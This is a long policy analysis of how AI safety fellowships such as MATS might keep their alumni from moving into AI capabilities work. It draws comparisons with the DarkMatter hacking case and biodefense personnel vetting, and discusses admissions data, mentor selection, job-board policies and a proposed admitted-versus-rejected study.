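Evenden's account of his work resembles what critics fear will happen on safety teams at AI companies. His tasks changed gradually, a manager explained each change, and leaving became expensive. But his recruiter had misled him, whereas people who join a frontier AI company know that it builds frontier models.

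### The 2021 settlement and the law on later jobs

In September 2021 prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the three men kept to certain terms. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) required them to pay a combined $1.685 million and cooperate with the FBI. For three years they needed approval before taking paid work connected with hacking, including teaching, conference talks and book deals. They also had to report their jobs, tax returns and assets.

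The men may never seek a US security clearance, and they may never work for the Emirates' security services or the companies that hack for them. Anyone who takes such a job after the three years must hand over everything he earns from it.

Separately, the US Department of State (2022) barred them from exporting defense goods or services for three years. The ban doesn't end automatically, so each man has to apply for reinstatement.

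The payments were a weaker deterrent than the restrictions. Prosecutors based the payments on what the men had earned at DarkMatter. Baier, its senior American executive for nearly three and a half years, paid the most, $750,000. If he earned close to half a million dollars a year, he kept about half of his pay.

Evenden thought the case set a terrible precedent. He believed that prosecutors cared only about attacks on American systems, and that Americans could now hack foreign targets from abroad with almost no consequences. He overstated this, since one of the two charges concerned unlicensed services to a foreign power. But the outcome shows that even a clear case, with repeated warnings on record, can end without a conviction.

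Congress tightened the general rules six months later. Former intelligence staff had already faced some reporting requirements since 2014. *Issuance of Intelligence Community Directive 712* (2023), from the ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies, explains the newer limits on the grounds that some jobs could give foreign governments expertise they might use against American interests. It doesn't mention DarkMatter, which is an obvious example, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the case caused the change.

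The US Code's *War and National Defense* title now bars people who held certain sensitive intelligence jobs from national security work for any foreign government for 30 months. The bar is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. The rules also cover companies that a foreign government controls or largely funds. People must report such jobs when they accept them and every year afterwards, and violations can carry up to five years in prison.

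Three features make the system workable. Agencies decide in advance which jobs are sensitive enough to be covered, and must tell people about the restrictions when they take one. Staff sign an agreement to report later employment. Agencies can also grant waivers of up to five years. In 2023 a waiver had to advance American interests, but in December 2024 Congress relaxed the test so that an agency only has to find that the job will do no harm.

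The rules restrict where former staff can work but not how they use their skills. An NSA hacker can leave the agency, join a private American firm the next day and keep hacking for a living, as long as the firm isn't working for a foreign government. People outside government can't easily judge whether the rules work, because the reports on former staff go to congressional committees.

### Biodefense and the anthrax letters

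Biodefense faces the same problem with much higher stakes. In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The US government then spent heavily on biodefense research, and many more scientists learned to work with dangerous pathogens.

Critics worried that each new worker could misuse the access and training that the job provided. By 2008 around 15,000 people in the United States had permission to handle the pathogens on a government control list. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that no agency was responsible for tracking the number of high-containment laboratories.

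Suppose, for illustration, that one worker in 100,000 would carry out an attack in any given year. The country could then expect one attack every 50 years with 2,000 workers, and one about every seven years with 15,000. Better screening or closer supervision might lower the rate enough to cancel the increase, and the extra scientists might develop vaccines that save more people than an attack would kill. Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, or of the break-even ratio for AI programs.

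The anthrax investigation made the worry about insiders more concrete. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. They believed he wanted to save an anthrax vaccine program he had devoted his career to. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

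Critics have disputed this conclusion. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found weaknesses in how the FBI validated its genetic tests and statistically analyzed the results. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he was guilty, and Senator Patrick Leahy, to whom one of the letters was addressed, said he didn't believe that one person had acted alone. The FBI replied that its case also rested on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory.

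Even if the FBI was right, the case is weak evidence about the growth in biodefense after 2001. Ivins had joined the laboratory more than 20 years before the letters, so that growth didn't create this insider. The case is better evidence that a respected expert on the protective side can be the danger, and that more money for the field can be a motive.

### Vetting and personnel reliability programs

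Under laws passed in 2001 and 2002, the FBI checks everyone who applies to work with the listed pathogens. The check excludes people with serious criminal records, among others, but it reveals little about someone with a clean record who changes later.

Under personnel reliability programs, which the US military first developed for people who handle nuclear weapons, supervisors certify that each person is fit for the job, then keep watching for signs of trouble such as drug use or mental illness. Colleagues are expected to report worrying behavior. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous listed pathogens have had to assess staff before giving them access and monitor them afterwards.

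A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reported in 2011 that Ivins's psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a security clearance, and that the Army could have found that history before the attacks. If the FBI was right that he sent the letters, better use of existing records in vetting might have prevented them.

A rule that looks obvious after an attack can still be a poor test in advance. If two of 15,000 workers are dangerous, a screening test that catches 90 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would probably flag both, along with about 150 harmless workers. In the anthrax case, the government publicly named the scientist Steven Hatfill as a "person of interest." He had done nothing wrong, and the government later agreed to pay him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

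In 2009, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a national personnel reliability program. It found little evidence that such programs can identify dangerous people and worried that they would drive good scientists away from the work. It preferred to strengthen a culture in which laboratory leaders and colleagues take responsibility for one another.

### What scientists knew about dual-use research

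Dual-use research could do both good and harm. Few biologists who do it ever intend an attack, so vetting can't address the risk that they will publish something dangerous without thinking about it. From 2004, two British researchers, Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, ran seminars to find out how life scientists thought about dual-use research, first in Britain and then in many other countries. They described published experiments with worrying implications and asked whether scientists should have done the work, published it or submitted it to outside review.

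Most participants had given little thought to how others might misuse their own research, and many knew little about the international treaty that bans biological weapons. They tended to favor publishing, often because they thought openness helps defenders or that someone else would make the same discovery anyway. People have also used that last argument, replaceability, to defend capabilities jobs.

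The seminars were good at revealing how scientists reasoned. They also taught attendees, who had to discuss a problem that many had never considered. But a lively discussion isn't evidence that anyone later designed an experiment differently.

A 2009 survey of American life scientists by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science comes closer to measuring conduct. About 15 percent of the nearly 2,000 respondents said that worries about misuse had led them to change something about their work, such as which projects they took on or what they shared. Most of the scientists invited didn't reply, and those who did may have cared more about the subject. The survey also didn't test whether ethics teaching had caused the changes.

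The evidence in both fields doesn't show that ethics teaching changes conduct. Research on hacking courses supports teaching ethics but doesn't show that it reduces misuse, Cyber Prevent had no comparison group, and evaluations of the biosecurity seminars mostly measured awareness. Ethics teaching is cheap and may still work, because some misuse comes from ignorance. The National Crime Agency found that some young gamers who paid for attacks on opponents didn't know this was a crime. People who build frontier models are rarely ignorant in this way, since many have heard the arguments about AI risk and either disagree or do the work anyway.

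### Four differences between the fields

The table compares the fields on the points that matter most for spillover. The AI column uses the estimates for MATS alumni.

| | Offensive cybersecurity | Biodefense | AI safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is misuse illegal? | Yes, if the system's owner hasn't given permission. Work for foreign governments may also need a license. | Yes. Handling listed pathogens also needs approval. | No. Capabilities work is legal. |
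| How common is misuse? | Minor misuse is common among teenagers. Nobody has a good figure for trained professionals. | Very rare. The best-known American case is disputed. | Roughly 2 to 10 percent of alumni do capabilities work, depending on the estimate. |
| Does anyone track trained people? | Agencies track former US intelligence staff from sensitive jobs, but colleges don't track most students. | Laboratories monitor American staff while they have access to listed pathogens. | Programs use voluntary surveys and public profiles. |
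| Who pays most for the skill? | Legitimate employers pay well, but DarkMatter paid its American managers far more than CyberPoint had. | Governments and drug companies, mostly for lawful work. | Frontier AI companies. |

The first difference, which affects all the others, is that permission distinguishes penetration testing from crime but does not distinguish AI safety work from capabilities work. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may type the same commands, but a court can check whether the system's owner gave permission.

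Harm is also more concentrated in biosecurity, where one biologist could kill many people, so biodefense programs have to look for a single rare individual. Capabilities spillover mostly comes from ordinary people taking ordinary jobs, and each usually adds only a little. To reduce it, a program needs to shift the choices of a whole cohort. An alumnus who makes a major discovery is a partial exception, but no background check would identify that person as a threat.

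Pay makes spillover harder to limit in AI than in the other two fields. A talented young hacker can earn a good living legally, which is why the crime agency advertises legitimate careers. In AI, the best-paid jobs are at the companies whose growth critics fear. DarkMatter similarly outbid the lawful employer. Some of the Americans joined despite explicit warnings that the work was illegal, so warnings against legal jobs at AI companies will probably have less effect.

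### Which safeguards could transfer

AI safety programs can't rely on criminal penalties as these fields do, because nobody can prosecute a fellow for joining a pretraining team. A government that wanted to ban or license capabilities work would have to regulate the companies first. If one did, training programs could base their own rules on that law, much as hacking courses use the law on unauthorized access.

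Background checks transfer poorly to AI safety programs because they screen for criminal records and signs of instability, neither of which predicts whether someone will accept a job at OpenAI. Programs can more usefully assess applicants' motives and understanding during selection. A program whose fellows handle dangerous material, such as tests of whether a model can help make weapons, would have a better reason to run security checks, but those checks would protect against theft or attack, not spillover.

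Career reporting transfers much better. A fellowship could ask participants to agree, before starting, to report their employer, team and type of work every year for five years. Staff who leave sensitive intelligence jobs sign something similar. A fellowship can't threaten anyone with prison, but it could make the agreement a condition of the stipend and follow up with people who don't answer. This would give it a much better count than MATS got from its 2024 survey, although alumni could still describe a capabilities job as safety work.

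Programs should make the reporting agreement clear from the beginning, as intelligence agencies do with their staff. If a program started asking alumni about their jobs only after they had moved to frontier companies, it would seem to be policing them, and many would ignore it.

Limits on later jobs are harder to copy. A 30-month bar on capabilities work after a fellowship would cover much of the period that matters to someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, but the program would have to decide which jobs count. American law can list six countries, but a list of AI companies would bar alumni from the safety teams MATS wants them to join, and a list of forbidden tasks would depend on information only the employer has. California, where MATS runs one of its two sites, also voids most contracts that stop someone from practicing a lawful profession.

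Programs could instead ask people to repay their support if they leave for capabilities work. The US government's CyberCorps scholarships pay for a student's cybersecurity education in return for a period of government service, and students who don't complete the service must repay the money as a loan. This approach suits AI safety better than a ban because it doesn't treat capabilities work as a crime.

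A repayment rule would still be weak against frontier companies. MATS's support for a technical fellow is worth far less than the stock OpenAI gave its average employee in 2025, and a new employer could repay the program on the fellow's behalf. Prosecutors anticipated this in the DarkMatter case and barred anyone else from reimbursing the men without consent, but a nonprofit would struggle to enforce such a term. The rule might also deter able applicants who are unsure about their careers, and a California court might treat it as another restraint on lawful work.

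Repayment would work better for longer and more expensive support, such as a funded doctorate. It would also deter people who want only the credential, although they are the most likely to have a rich employer willing to repay the money for them.

The crime agency's other method, giving people a legal and attractive use for their skills, is unproven but suits AI well. Most MATS alumni seem to prefer safety work when they can get it, so a program could limit spillover by admitting only as many people as safety employers can hire, or by helping to create jobs before training people for them. The agency's experience with fraud offenders suggests that applicants motivated mainly by money would still leave.

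Evenden says he might have left sooner if leaving had been easier, and a few months of money might have been enough. A cheaper measure could be a fund that covers living costs for people in frontier companies who have come to think their work is dangerous, while they look for another job. The fund would have to compete with much larger sums, since many employees would lose stock by leaving. But it could help those who have already made up their minds, and it wouldn't require anyone to agree on a definition of capabilities work, because the employees would decide for themselves.

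## How programs screen, teach and place people to limit spillover

A fellowship can't forbid its alumni to join a frontier company, so it can limit spillover mainly through its outreach, admissions, teaching, choice of mentors and the jobs it helps people find. Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* describes how MATS made these choices in 2023. It responds to worries that alumni would outnumber the jobs for them, that MATS would add people to capabilities work, and that fellows would defer too much to their mentors.

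Kidd pointed out that alumni had started three teams that were hiring. MATS also offered a four-month extension, because two months was sometimes too short to tell who was promising. The extension takes more of mentors' time and requires another stipend, and in the 2024 follow-up, few extension fellows had jobs at safety organizations within five months. Kidd would also count alumni who returned to industry as successes if they gained skills that later got them alignment jobs, so nobody could call a capabilities job a failure until years afterwards.

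MATS tried to avoid adding people to capabilities work by selecting for concern about catastrophic risk and making itself less attractive than comparable industry programs. It paid much less than an industry internship, asked applicants to engage with difficult questions about AI safety, and expected them to know the material in an introductory course. Low pay puts off people who only want money, but also people with children or debts. MATS has since raised its pay from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 for January 2027. Kidd was prepared to accept a few participants going into capabilities work, because he thought one added safety researcher outweighed several added capabilities researchers.

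To discourage deference, MATS invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another and mixed fellows with different mentors in housing and discussion groups. These measures cost little, but Kidd's only evidence that they worked was that several fellows had changed mentors. They also conflict with the measures against spillover, because a program that recruits people who already share its concerns will get fellows who share many of its other assumptions too.

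### Whom to reach

In 2023 MATS recruited mostly within the AI safety and effective altruism communities, but its outreach has since broadened. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no machine-learning experience and policy professionals with backgrounds in fields such as national security and nuclear policy. MATS estimated that the first application form for summer 2026 would take one to two hours.

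Kidd's main defense of MATS in 2023 was that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway. That argument is weakest for the newcomers to AI whom MATS now invites. A mathematician who learns machine learning at MATS could greatly help or harm safety, depending on the job she takes next. A nuclear policy specialist poses less risk, because a few months at MATS won't qualify him to train frontier models.

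Introductory courses reach far more people than fellowships do, and their organizers know much less about each participant. In its course description, *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds now work on making AI go well. If one in 50 of those trained had gone into capabilities work because of a course, that would be 200 people, which could rival the number in safety. The true share may be far lower, since a short course teaches much less than a fellowship and many participants may already have worked in AI.

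BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* compared staff ratings of applicants with how the same people did on the course. Staff had rated 25 percent of all participants "neutral", compared with 20 percent of the strong ones, so the ratings predicted success only slightly. Staff thought they had underrated applicants who were vague about how they would have an impact, and changed the application form to ask about this better.

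ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people each, looked in 2026 for applicants who were motivated to work on AI safety and had already taken a first step, such as finishing a course or attending a local group's events. A first step is easy to check, and asking for one discourages the least interested people, but it also favors students whose universities have a group. Screening applicants doesn't limit who can use ARENA's curriculum, because it is public.

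### MATS's summer 2026 admissions

For summer 2026, MATS planned its largest program so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and put applicants through several stages. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website dated 10 May that analyzes admissions data from five cohorts, describes these stages most fully. The site is unsigned and isn't part of MATS's own website, but it probably comes from MATS, because its figures match the ones MATS has published and it refers to internal memos and planning. Several of its written summaries don't match its tables.

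According to the site, about 2,200 people applied to MATS. They described their background and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track, for people who run experiments, research skills counted for 50 percent of the score, technical ability for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. Roughly the top 600 then applied to particular streams, where mentors reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list.

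The empirical score gave no separate weight to concern about AI risk, so that concern could affect the result only in the first stage or through mentors' preferences. MATS tells applicants it wants people committed to safety and responsible governance, "not just a general career in AI". Mentors who mostly need someone to finish a project may not apply that standard strictly.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes applying to the next round, for autumn 2026. The writer had a degree in mathematics and computer science but no machine-learning experience on their résumé. They applied to nine streams and were accepted by one, run by OpenAI's safety team. They took two tests of about 90 minutes each, wrote about 4,500 words of essays, and then had a 25-minute interview, mostly about research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. They suspected that their essay had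 mattered most.

This person was already entering AI before MATS, since they gave up a place on a machine learning master's course to attend. They applied because they were interested in AI safety and thought MATS would get them into the field faster. They also applied to a stream at Meta's superintelligence lab without being excited about its work, so even a sincere applicant may apply to some streams for reasons other than interest in the work.

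Applying takes a lot of time. The writer spent 35 to 40 hours on it and thought that 18 hours before the interview would have been enough. If 600 people each spent 18 hours, that would total 10,800 hours, more than five years of one person's full-time work. Much of that time goes into thinking about AI safety, which may be useful even to people who are rejected.

### The question about AI risks

The summer application asked people to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, a page on the same site, tests whether this score predicted which applicants at least one stream would rank. The table divides the 2,199 scored applicants into fifths.

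| Applicants by score | Average score | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

About 188 people were ranked, 64 from the highest fifth and 17 from the lowest. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.646 here, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

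Counting the kinds of AI safety activity applicants had done was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.525. The analyst suggests that one serious program may show more commitment than three superficial ones, even though the three produce a higher count. Years of involvement did slightly better, at 0.597, among the 1,235 people who gave a usable answer. The site recommends keeping the ranking question and asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed instead of counting their activities.

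The result shows only that the scores predict mentors' choices, not what applicants do later. A mentor might rank someone highly for experimental skills, and that person could join a pretraining team two years later. Part of the relationship may also come from earlier stages, since people with low scores were less likely to reach the mentors at all. Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached them, the AUC was 0.612. The site calls this a substantial drop from 0.646, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

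The question may also measure familiarity more than concern. People who have read the usual introductions to AI risk will probably give nearly the expected order, but someone who has thought hard and reached an unusual conclusion may score badly, even though MATS tells fellows not to defer.

Applicants can also learn the expected order, so the question, like Lermen's proposed test, works best while few people know the answers. A language model could probably supply a reasonable ranking in seconds. For summer 2025, MATS banned applicants from using language models to write any part of the application unless a task explicitly allowed it, and warned that it monitored for this. For its new residency, MATS allows AI tools if applicants disclose how they used them. Neither rule can stop someone from asking a chatbot which risks matter most and typing the answer.

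Still, the question takes each applicant only a few minutes. If MATS had automatically rejected the lowest fifth, it would have had about 450 fewer applicants to assess and lost 17 of the 188 whom streams ranked. That might be a reasonable trade, but MATS would need to follow those people's careers to find out whether the rule had reduced spillover.

### Coding tests and mentors' ratings

The site recommends giving the CodeSignal coding test less weight or dropping it. In three cohorts, applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in (AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78), but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings.

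Ratings exist only for people who were admitted, which is one reason for caution. If MATS admits weak coders only when they excel at something else, coding ability can look useless among fellows even when it matters. If the coding test really does add little, though, dropping it would be one of the easiest ways to reduce spillover. The test selects for a skill that frontier companies also test for, and MATS would lose little by giving that skill less weight.

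*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another page on the site, examines how well applications predict mentors' ratings of MATS fellows. Each rating is the average of scores for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. Information from the application accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings across the three cohorts. The site's summary gives the share as "less than 25%", which is lower than two of those figures. The samples had only 55 to 67 fellows each, so these shares are uncertain, but even the highest leaves most of the variation unexplained.

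The site also found that one general impression of a fellow accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in mentors' scores. Mentors who like someone's research tend to give that person a high score for commitment too. MATS therefore can't treat the mission-alignment score as independent evidence of motive.

*Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, although Kidd had said in the quality dispute that they were rising. The number of applicants grew from 878 to 2,210 between the seventh and tenth cohorts. Steady ratings during this growth are some evidence against a collapse in quality, but mentors may have changed their expectations.

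### What to teach

In 2023, MATS taught fellows to survey a field and notice gaps, to design and carry out experiments, and to work backwards from a threat to useful research. The third skill is the most relevant to spillover because it involves considering why a project would make AI safer. But fellows have shown limited interest in MATS's strategy workshops.

BlueDot handles the same problem by strongly recommending, but not requiring, that people take its strategy course before its technical one. A requirement would ensure that everyone heard the case for caution before learning the technical material, but experienced engineers would have to spend time on ideas they might already know. The weak evidence for ethics teaching in cybersecurity and biosecurity suggests that hearing the case may not change what people do.

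MATS reports that the hiring managers and others it interviewed in late 2025 suggested giving technical fellows practice on large, shared codebases like those at companies. The interviewees also suggested placing governance fellows in congressional offices, think tanks or government agencies, because people learn how institutions work mostly by being there.

These suggestions have opposite implications for spillover. Practice on a large codebase would help a fellow join a safety team at a frontier company, but it would be just as useful on a pretraining team. Experience in a congressional office helps someone write AI policy but is of very little use on a pretraining team. A program concerned about spillover could therefore expand its governance training first, though it would need mentors who know government well.

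Changing the curriculum may limit spillover less than organizers hope, because fellows leave with more than skills. The site's *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. When alumni named how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the summary, connections and credentials came ahead of skill, but skill was the most common single answer. A fellow who learns only AI safety strategy would still leave with a stronger résumé and new contacts at AI companies.

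### Which mentors to use

Mentors probably influence spillover more than lessons do, because they rank applicants, shape projects and write the references that employers trust. In *MATS mentor selection*, Daniel Filan explains how MATS chose its mentors for winter 2024–25. The 87 researchers who applied to mentor wanted about 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for 80.

MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30 and ended up with 12, who worked at nonprofits, policy think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of frontier companies. Each advisor focused on mentor applicants in their own field, and the typical applicant received four reviews. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and chose some rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Filan calls this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, advisors pick mentors,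 and mentors pick fellows.

This gives MATS expertise its own staff may lack, but it requires roughly 350 reviews by busy people. The process can also spread advisors' errors. If most advisors think a research area is valuable for safety when it mainly improves products, they will favor mentors in that area, who will then train fellows to do more of it. MATS tried to correct for its advisors' biases by accepting some lower-rated mentors.

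A critic objected that outsiders couldn't judge MATS's advisors because MATS had published only general information about them, such as how many worked in each field. MATS answered that anonymity encouraged honest ratings. The critic suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named, and MATS later published some of their names. Naming advisors has little downside and would let critics check how many work at frontier companies, although it wouldn't reveal their individual ratings.

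Someone who accepts Habryka's test would want fewer mentors from frontier companies. Fellows would then have less contact with people who work on the newest models, and perhaps fewer alumni would get safety jobs. MATS could provide evidence by reporting fellows' later jobs, grouped by their mentor's employer. If fellows with company mentors were no more likely than others to end up in capabilities work, the objection would be much weaker.

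The typical MATS fellow shared a mentor with two others in winter 2024–25, up from one the summer before. Larger groups let MATS admit more people with the same number of mentors, but they leave mentors less time with each fellow to correct naive ideas or notice when someone is losing interest in safety.

### The founding and biosecurity tracks

In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to start AI safety organizations and another on preventing catastrophic biological risks from AI. The cohort began on 28 September, so there are no results yet.

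The founding track is based on Kidd's argument that the field has too few founders. If it works, it could create jobs for other alumni, which would ease the first of the three worries Kidd answered in 2023. Habryka fears that new founders will sell training environments to frontier companies. Founding a company also differs from taking a job because other people's careers depend on the founder's choice of customers.

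MATS's residency, which lasts much longer than a fellowship, has safeguards that the founding track could copy. Applicants to its incubation track must say what they plan to test in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them change or stop the project. Where relevant, they must also explain how they will handle governance, publication and dual-use risks. These questions take an afternoon to answer and make founders think about misuse early. But MATS would need some influence after paying out the money, such as a board seat, to stop a founder who later finds it profitable to ignore the plan.

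The biosecurity track probably poses little risk of capabilities spillover, since most of its fellows will be learning to prevent biological harm. But someone might misuse or publish hazardous knowledge, so the track needs security checks and limits on access.

### Where to help people find jobs

Employers told MATS that they learned more about candidates by working with them directly, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from interviews or publications. They wanted fellowships to provide standard mentor evaluations of qualities such as independence and research taste. Some also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, although fellows would finish less research.

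Better evaluations of fellows could help a safety nonprofit hire someone it would otherwise reject. But a fellow could show the same evaluation to a pretraining team. A program could limit this by sending evaluations directly to safety employers instead of giving them to fellows. Fellows might reasonably resent that, and the arrangement would be awkward at a company where safety and capabilities teams share recruiters.

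Job boards influence many more careers than any single fellowship. After criticism in 2024, the manager of the 80,000 Hours job board said it had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety jobs. He thought security jobs were worth listing even at a reckless company, because the world is safer if its models don't leak. He said he would reconsider listing a safety team's jobs if the team published no relevant research for about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. 80,000 Hours staff have also described a policy of not posting capabilities jobs at frontier companies.

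The drawback of screening job listings is that some useful jobs will never reach readers, and staff must judge from a job description what someone will do. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* argued that the screening wasn't strict enough, because OpenAI had behaved too recklessly and manipulatively to deserve free help with recruitment. One critic guessed there was a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI alignment listing was really a capabilities job with some safety language.

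Another critic asked who would benefit from such listings. Someone who first hears of OpenAI from a job board probably won't contribute much to safety there, but a hesitant applicant might treat the listing as an endorsement. 80,000 Hours changed its disclaimers, and it tells readers in its guidance that some jobs at frontier companies may be extremely harmful. A third person suggested separating employers the organization endorses from jobs that might be useful, and expected at least 10 percent of visitors to see listings as endorsements. 80,000 Hours could check that estimate with a short survey of the board's users.

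In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would also stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager now thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years, and wanted experienced people to work on that instead. The board still lists junior jobs in those fields because they can build useful skills. About 88 percent of its users were already clicking only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI.

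The manager admitted that the job board might lose readers and that the decision could be wrong, and he directed people to other job boards. He didn't discuss capabilities spillover. Moving an experienced manager from a malaria charity to an AI safety nonprofit is a gain if AI is the more urgent problem, but moving them to a frontier company might help that company grow, even if the job is unrelated to research.

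Stricter rules on one job board also have limited effect if other boards list the same jobs. In mid-2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, which 80,000 Hours recommends, listed a $325,000-a-year job modeling catastrophic risks at OpenAI. That job would pass 80,000 Hours' test for direct safety work, but critics who want all OpenAI jobs removed would have to persuade each board separately.

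### A study of admitted and narrowly rejected applicants

None of this evidence shows whether any measure changes how many people go into capabilities work. Alumni surveys can't show this because they leave out rejected applicants, and according to the site, MATS should treat its 2025 survey as an upper bound. One of its tables implies that about four in five respondents worked at a frontier company. That is so far from Kidd's estimate for company safety jobs that the table probably contains an error.

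A better study would compare people who barely got into MATS with people who barely missed, as economists have done with college admissions. Researchers could start with the roughly 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list, comparing those who never got a place with the lowest-ranked people who did. They would compare applicants within the same stream where possible, because each stream has its own ranking. Two outside reviewers who don't know who got in would classify everyone's job after one year and after three.

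The main difficulty is that few people in either group take capabilities jobs. If 4 percent of the rejected group and 10 percent of the admitted group did, the study would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. That would take five cohorts if each added about 60 people to each group. A large effect on safety work is much easier to detect. If 40 percent of the rejected group and 70 percent of the admitted group work in safety, about 40 people in each group are enough.

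At these invented rates, with 280 people in each group, MATS would have added about 84 safety researchers and 17 capabilities researchers. The program would then do good on balance if one added safety researcher makes up for more than 0.2 added capabilities researchers.

MATS could get the first results without waiting years by using its application records to look up where people who narrowly missed a place in 2024 and 2025 work now. This should be more complete than the LinkedIn count in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, because MATS already knows the names. Some people would still be impossible to find, and MATS should ask future applicants for permission to follow their careers.

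The groups wouldn't be perfectly comparable, since mentors had reasons for ranking one above the other. A lottery among nearly tied applicants for the last few places would solve this. The site's analysis suggests that fine distinctions among strong applicants are largely guesswork, so a lottery might lower quality only slightly. Mentors would probably object to losing control over who joins them, so MATS could limit the lottery to mentors who volunteer.

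Kidd has written that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers who can't find better options. Some will join other fellowships, as the writer with the OpenAI place might have done if another program hadn't rejected them first. Others will reapply to MATS and get in. Researchers should count everyone in their original group and record any later fellowships, so that the study measures what MATS adds beyond the other available programs.

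The same records could show whether answers to the question about AI risks help predict who will do capabilities work. If 5 percent of the 2,199 applicants who answered it eventually did such work, that would be about 110 people, enough to see whether low scorers were much more likely to be among them. At the same rate, a single cohort of 120 fellows would include only six, far too few to tell.

A study like this needs money and access to private records, and a program has little reason to risk an embarrassing result. Funders could solve this by requiring follow-up as a condition of their grants and paying for it separately. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, could require its grantees to use the same job categories and publish the results, favorable or not.
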